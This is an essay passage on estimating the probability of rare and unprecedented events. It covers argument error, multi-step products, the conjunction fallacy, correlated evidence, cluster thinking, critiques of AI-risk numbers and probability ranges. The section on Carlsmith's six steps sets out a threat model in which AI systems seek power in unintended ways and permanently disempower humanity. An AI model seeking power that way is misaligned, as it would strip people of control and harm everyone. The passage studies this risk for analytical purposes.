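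Delphi panels did best in the review, at least on ordinary questions. They were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 of 16 comparisons. In another experiment, people who saw one another's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A panel that exchanges reasons could in principle notice a badly chosen reference class or a mistaken theory. But Goodwin and Wright point out that panels usually have too many questions for anyone to explain their reasoning in detail.

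Their review cannot show which method is best for rare events, because it draws mostly on studies of ordinary events. They found weaknesses in every method, so they recommend that organisations invite people to challenge their assumptions, for example by appointing a devil's advocate, or protect themselves against harmful surprises without trying to predict them. Protection still needs some forecast, though a less exact one. A city can build a flood wall without knowing when the next flood will come, but it has to decide how high to make the wall.

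## How much confidence is left when the argument itself may be wrong?

Suppose an engineer calculates that a new dam has a one-in-a-billion chance of bursting next year. The figure is reliable only if the engineer used the right theory, described the dam correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes. If any of these conditions fails, the real chance could be far higher, and nobody can tell from the calculation how much higher. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how to allow for this possibility, which can be called argument error.

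### The argument error formula

Call the event X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen either with the argument sound or with it flawed. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the probability of X. Each is the chance of being in that case multiplied by the chance of X in that case:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The engineer's figure of one in a billion is only P(X | A), the chance that the dam bursts if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 0.1% chance that the dam bursts if it is. The sound case still contributes about one in a billion to the total, and the flawed case adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the engineer's figure.

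Even if the engineer proved that a burst was impossible, the total would still be one in a million, because the proof might be wrong. Physicists have given much smaller numbers than the engineer's. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a co-author of the collider safety review spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw in the argument and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each only one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², and the 10⁻⁴⁰ would add almost nothing.

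The formula matters much less for moderate probabilities. If the engineer had said 10%, the same small chance of a flaw would leave the answer at almost exactly 10%. The formula also limits how sure anyone can be that an event *will* happen. Suppose an argument gives an event a 99.99% chance, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the event has a 20% chance. The event's overall probability is then 96%. A forecaster who would give even odds without the argument can't reach 99% unless the chance of a flaw is 2% or less.

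Some tiny probabilities are trustworthy even when the argument for them may be wrong. A lottery ticket may have one chance in 14 million of winning, and a buyer can believe that figure even though the draw might be rigged. A rigged draw is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so the chance of winning is about the same either way.

### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and his co-authors look for flaws in three places. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, as it did at Castle Bravo, or somebody may slip in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. To estimate how common such flaws are, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields:

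| What researchers counted | Rate | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted biomedical papers, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best | 0.1% to 1% | More than a third of retractions are for misconduct, and many flawed papers stay in print |
| Wrong drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% | Hospital staff have less time to check than scientists do |
| Wrong statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% | Most were rounding or copying errors, which may not affect the conclusion |
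| Spreadsheets with errors | 88% | One error in a large spreadsheet may be harmless |

These rates are hard to apply to a particular argument. The forecaster needs the chance that an error large enough to change the conclusion remains after other people have checked the work. Even the retraction figure depends on a statistical adjustment, since the raw rate was only 0.006%. Physics may be less prone to error than medicine, but its arguments can be very long. One safety analysis for an American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk was below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the limit the analysis calculated.

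Two researchers later reported a flaw in that analysis: it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than before, at one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Thomas argues that people can learn from their own survival, in which case this may not have been a flaw.

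The chance of the event if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. One approach is to ask what a sensible person would believe without the argument. If somebody bungles a proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, nobody should start to worry, because there was never any reason to think it would. With a dam, or a machine that could make black holes according to some theories, there is a known way for things to go wrong. Ord and his co-authors admit that few people have any idea what number to use in such cases, but they don't think anyone should assume a very low one without giving a reason.

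A second argument helps more than refining the first. Suppose another engineer, using a different theory and different data, also concludes that the dam is safe, and this argument also has a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If the errors are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of a burst is still 0.1% when both are flawed, the total chance of a burst falls from one in a million to about two in a billion.

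### Carlsmith's six steps

The formula treats an argument as either sound or flawed. Many forecasts of unprecedented events instead have several steps, each of them uncertain, and the forecaster multiplies the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, did this for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

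| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
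| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the steps could account for that increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from 5% to 12%. Subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

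He considered the numbers tentative and published them mainly so that people could say where they disagreed, which a single figure for the whole argument would not show. Someone who accepts everything except the third step, for example, can replace 40% with 10% and get 1.3% overall.

### Do long products come out too low?

Yudkowsky thinks this method is biased and nobody should use it. *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his objection, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and his chance of the nomination was 75% on prediction markets, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures for the last two stages.

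The main mistake is to estimate the chance of passing each stage without taking into account that the candidate has passed the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a weak one has 10%. A strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time, so the chance that this candidate passes them all is about 27%. Before the race, the chance of passing any one stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives only 1.6%. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and so has about an 81% chance of passing the other two.

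In principle, forecasters know that they should assume the earlier stages went well. Yudkowsky's point is that it is hard to imagine a surprising success and then change one's mind as much as the real thing would require. He adds three other reasons why the product may be too low:

- There may be another route to the outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.
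- People avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each deserve 97%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each of them 80% gets 11%.
- A sceptic can always divide the event into more steps.

All of these are errors in choosing the numbers or the steps. If the steps are all necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, the product is right. One election is also too little evidence to tell how often such products are too low, and Silver's 2% might have been reasonable in 2015 even if his reasoning was not. Carlsmith knew of the objection and tried to guard against it by rewriting his argument with three steps. He again got about 5%, though he admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of six. He accepted that 5% was a lower limit, since catastrophe could also happen in ways that didn't fit his steps, and he would have added a percentage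 point or two for those. But he also pointed out that some events really do need many conditions, and that a single overall estimate can hide them.

### Why detailed stories seem too likely

People who judge a story as a whole tend to make the opposite mistake. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, although an invasion was only one of many things that could have caused a break. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. People often find a story more convincing when a detail is added, even though the detail cannot make it more probable.

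In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky quotes a passage on how lawyers exploit the fact that a detailed story can be more persuasive than a list of alternatives, even when it is less likely. A prosecutor rarely tells a jury that the defendant killed for money, or from jealousy, or for revenge, because offering alternatives sounds weak. If each motive has an independent 30% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 66%, and the chance that all three are is under 3%. But a story that combines all three may well be the most persuasive.

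Yudkowsky tests his own arguments by working out the details and then seeing whether he can shorten the argument to fit on a T-shirt. If the short version still makes sense, the argument probably doesn't need every detail to be true. A reader replied that Yudkowsky's several routes to very fast AI progress showed only that it was possible, while he seemed to treat it as inevitable. The reader had a point, because three routes with a 1% chance each give at most a 3% chance combined, so a forecaster still has to estimate how likely each route is.

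A forecaster can estimate the probability of a detailed scenario as a whole, then estimate it again by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If the first estimate is 40% and the second is 2%, at least one is badly wrong, and going through the steps again may show which.

### Alternatives that nobody has conceived

Neither method allows for possibilities that are missing from everyone's list. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is more than 100 times older. Among other things, he had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his arithmetic could not have revealed the omission.

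In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that such cases are normal. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out the rivals they can think of, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that later generations accepted, even though the evidence of the time supported those theories about as well as the ones scientists believed. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Critics reply that science now has far more people, better instruments and stronger incentives to look for rivals, so the past is a poor reference class for the present.

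Many forecasts of unprecedented events work by elimination too. Someone who argues that no known process could cause a disaster, or that no known safeguard could prevent it, could be missing an unknown one. A forecaster who gives two explanations 60% and 40% could reserve 20% for one that nobody has thought of, which would lower them to 48% and 32%. But nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts, which is one reason the last part of the argument error formula is so hard to estimate. Carlsmith similarly suspected that visions of the future as specific as the one in his own report are generally wrong, often in ways that their authors never discussed.

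### When does agreement add confidence?

Several arguments together can support more confidence than any one of them, provided that they couldn't all be wrong for the same reason. This is easiest to see with odds, which are the chance that an event will happen divided by the chance that it won't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, an argument triples the odds if we are three times as likely to find it when the event will happen as when it won't.

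| Three arguments that each triple the odds | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Partly dependent (the second multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the third by 1.2) | 5.4 to 9 | 38% |
| Three versions of one argument | 3 to 9 | 25% |

To tell which row applies, a forecaster can ask whether the second argument would still reach the same conclusion if the first were mistaken. Three newspapers that report the same press release count as one source. The dependence can also be harder to see. Experts and statistical models both overestimated energy costs because they relied on the same historical record.

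In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues found that several methods of forecasting artificial general intelligence had shifted to earlier dates. Besides the 13-year shift in the survey of AI researchers, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Updating the data in models based on computing power moved their dates from around 2050 to around 2030. Sarma and colleagues call these methods independent and conclude that the agreement between them strengthens the signal.

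Agreement among the methods does add confidence, but probably not much, because the methods are not very independent. The researchers and the Metaculus forecasters were watching the same AI systems improve, and many of them had presumably read the same forecasts based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They also note that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones predicting the earliest dates, so their spending doesn't confirm their forecasts. The rapid progress that moved all these dates is real evidence, but it should be counted roughly once, not once for each method. The methods also define their targets differently, and Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, so the forecasts can move in the same direction without agreeing on a date.

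### One long argument or many weak ones?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks decision-makers should rely on many rough arguments instead of one long one. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts these two approaches. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the question from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weights each by how likely it is to survive further scrutiny.

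One of Karnofsky's examples is an argument by Robin Hanson for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. It has ten steps, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, they multiply to about 1.3%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the product drops to about one in five million. Leaving out a necessary step could inflate the estimate just as much. A long product can be too high if the argument omits necessary conditions, which is Karnofsky's worry, or too low if it omits other routes to the outcome, which is Yudkowsky's.

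Cluster thinking limits the damage from a wrong argument by capping the weight of any uncertain perspective. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than a shaky one that it is ten times as important. Karnofsky's main evidence is that successful forecasters in politics and finance generally combine several models and avoid letting any one dominate. He still values long arguments for discussion and for finding new ideas, because they make assumptions visible and can lead to surprising conclusions.

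His approach has two weaknesses for unprecedented events. Cluster thinkers often give some weight to the view that whatever seems normal is right, which counts against every unprecedented event, including those that later happen. Cluster thinkers also assign the weights informally, so they can easily count one argument several times. For example, expert opinion, common sense and the record of similar projects may look like three perspectives when the experts have only drawn on the other two.

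### The case against using numbers at all

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no method yields usable probabilities for human extinction caused by AI. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that governments need to justify burdensome policies to those who bear the burden, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly, and that none of the available numbers is justified well enough for this purpose. The essay doesn't claim that such probabilities are meaningless.

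Narayanan and Kapoor consider three sources for a probability. The first is past cases, and they see no suitable reference class. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

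According to the essay, a forecaster's record can't justify these numbers, because mistakes about rare events barely change the forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another also knows it but never says less than 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling the two apart confidently by their Brier scores would take about a trillion questions. Under another common scoring rule, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so guessing high is safer.

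Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection bias also makes published estimates too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their estimates won't remove a bias that they share. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument error formula doesn't help either, because no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, so that probability will always be a guess. These guesses matter because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development.

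### What the sceptics leave unanswered

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

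Governments also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The precaution is worth the money if the risk is above 0.2%, so a government that accepts these figures and turns it down is acting as if the risk were lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed engineers' warnings. Like people assessing the risk from AI, those engineers had no large trials to draw on. The paper argues that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in managing risk, and that there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is one of the options. It also argues that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny, in reply to the objection that almost everything would be forbidden if a tiny probability of catastrophe were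 enough to forbid it.

The trillion-question calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that few of the questions concern rare events. A thousand questions about one-in-a-million events would show that a forecaster who never says less than 1% is estimating too high. If 1% were right, about ten of the events should happen, but almost certainly none would. Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection is the real obstacle to such a test, because there aren't a thousand questions that resemble extinction from AI.

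On more ordinary questions, there is good evidence that precise numbers contain real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with a case in which vagueness did harm. In 1961, American military chiefs privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

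Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the tournament in which Tetlock's team had found the superforecasters, and rounded them to imitate vaguer language. To imitate "low", "medium" and "high", for example, they replaced every forecast with 16.7%, 50% or 83.3%. If the numbers had been false precision, rounding would have done no harm. Instead the average Brier score got worse:

| Number of categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
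|---|---|---|
| Seven | 2% worse | 40% worse |
| Three | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| Two | 31% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters lost so much partly because their scores were so good before rounding. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004, but rounding the forecast to 16.7% raises it to 0.028, which is 70 times as high. The typical loss was smaller than these averages suggest, though still large.

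This answers people who think that nobody can put a useful probability on a unique political event, a dispute that Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace back to John Stuart Mill. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events. Rounding can destroy information only if the forecast contains some, and the forecasters in the study had plenty of relevant news and made their predictions 76 days ahead on average.

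### Giving a range instead of a number

A middle position is to state a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%, and treat every value in it as reasonable. Many philosophers and statisticians think a range describes weak evidence more honestly than a single number. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about a tennis match might both say 50%, but the second has much less evidence for it.

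New evidence can shift a range of probabilities. If an argument triples the odds, a range of 1% to 20% becomes 3% to 43%. But someone who starts with every probability between 0 and 100% learns nothing from the argument, because the range stays the same. A useful range therefore needs some justification for its endpoints, and forecasters may disagree about those as much as they did about a single number.

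Philosophers also disagree about how to act on a range of probabilities. Adam Elga (2010) imagined two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others, so they could turn down both. Elga concluded that rational people should assign each event a single probability. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together.

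A range is most useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view. They want governments to choose policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their essay agreed, but added that the policies should also work if the risk is high.

The dam's engineer could use a range too. The calculation still gives one in a billion if the argument is sound. Suppose the chance of a flaw is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and the chance of a burst if there is a flaw is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The total chance of a burst is then between two in a billion and one in 10,000. If strengthening the dam would be worthwhile only for a risk above one in 1,000, the owners can leave it alone without settling on a number. If it would be worthwhile for a risk of one in a million,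 they don't yet know enough to decide. A second engineer with a different method might help them, but a more exact version of the same calculation wouldn't.
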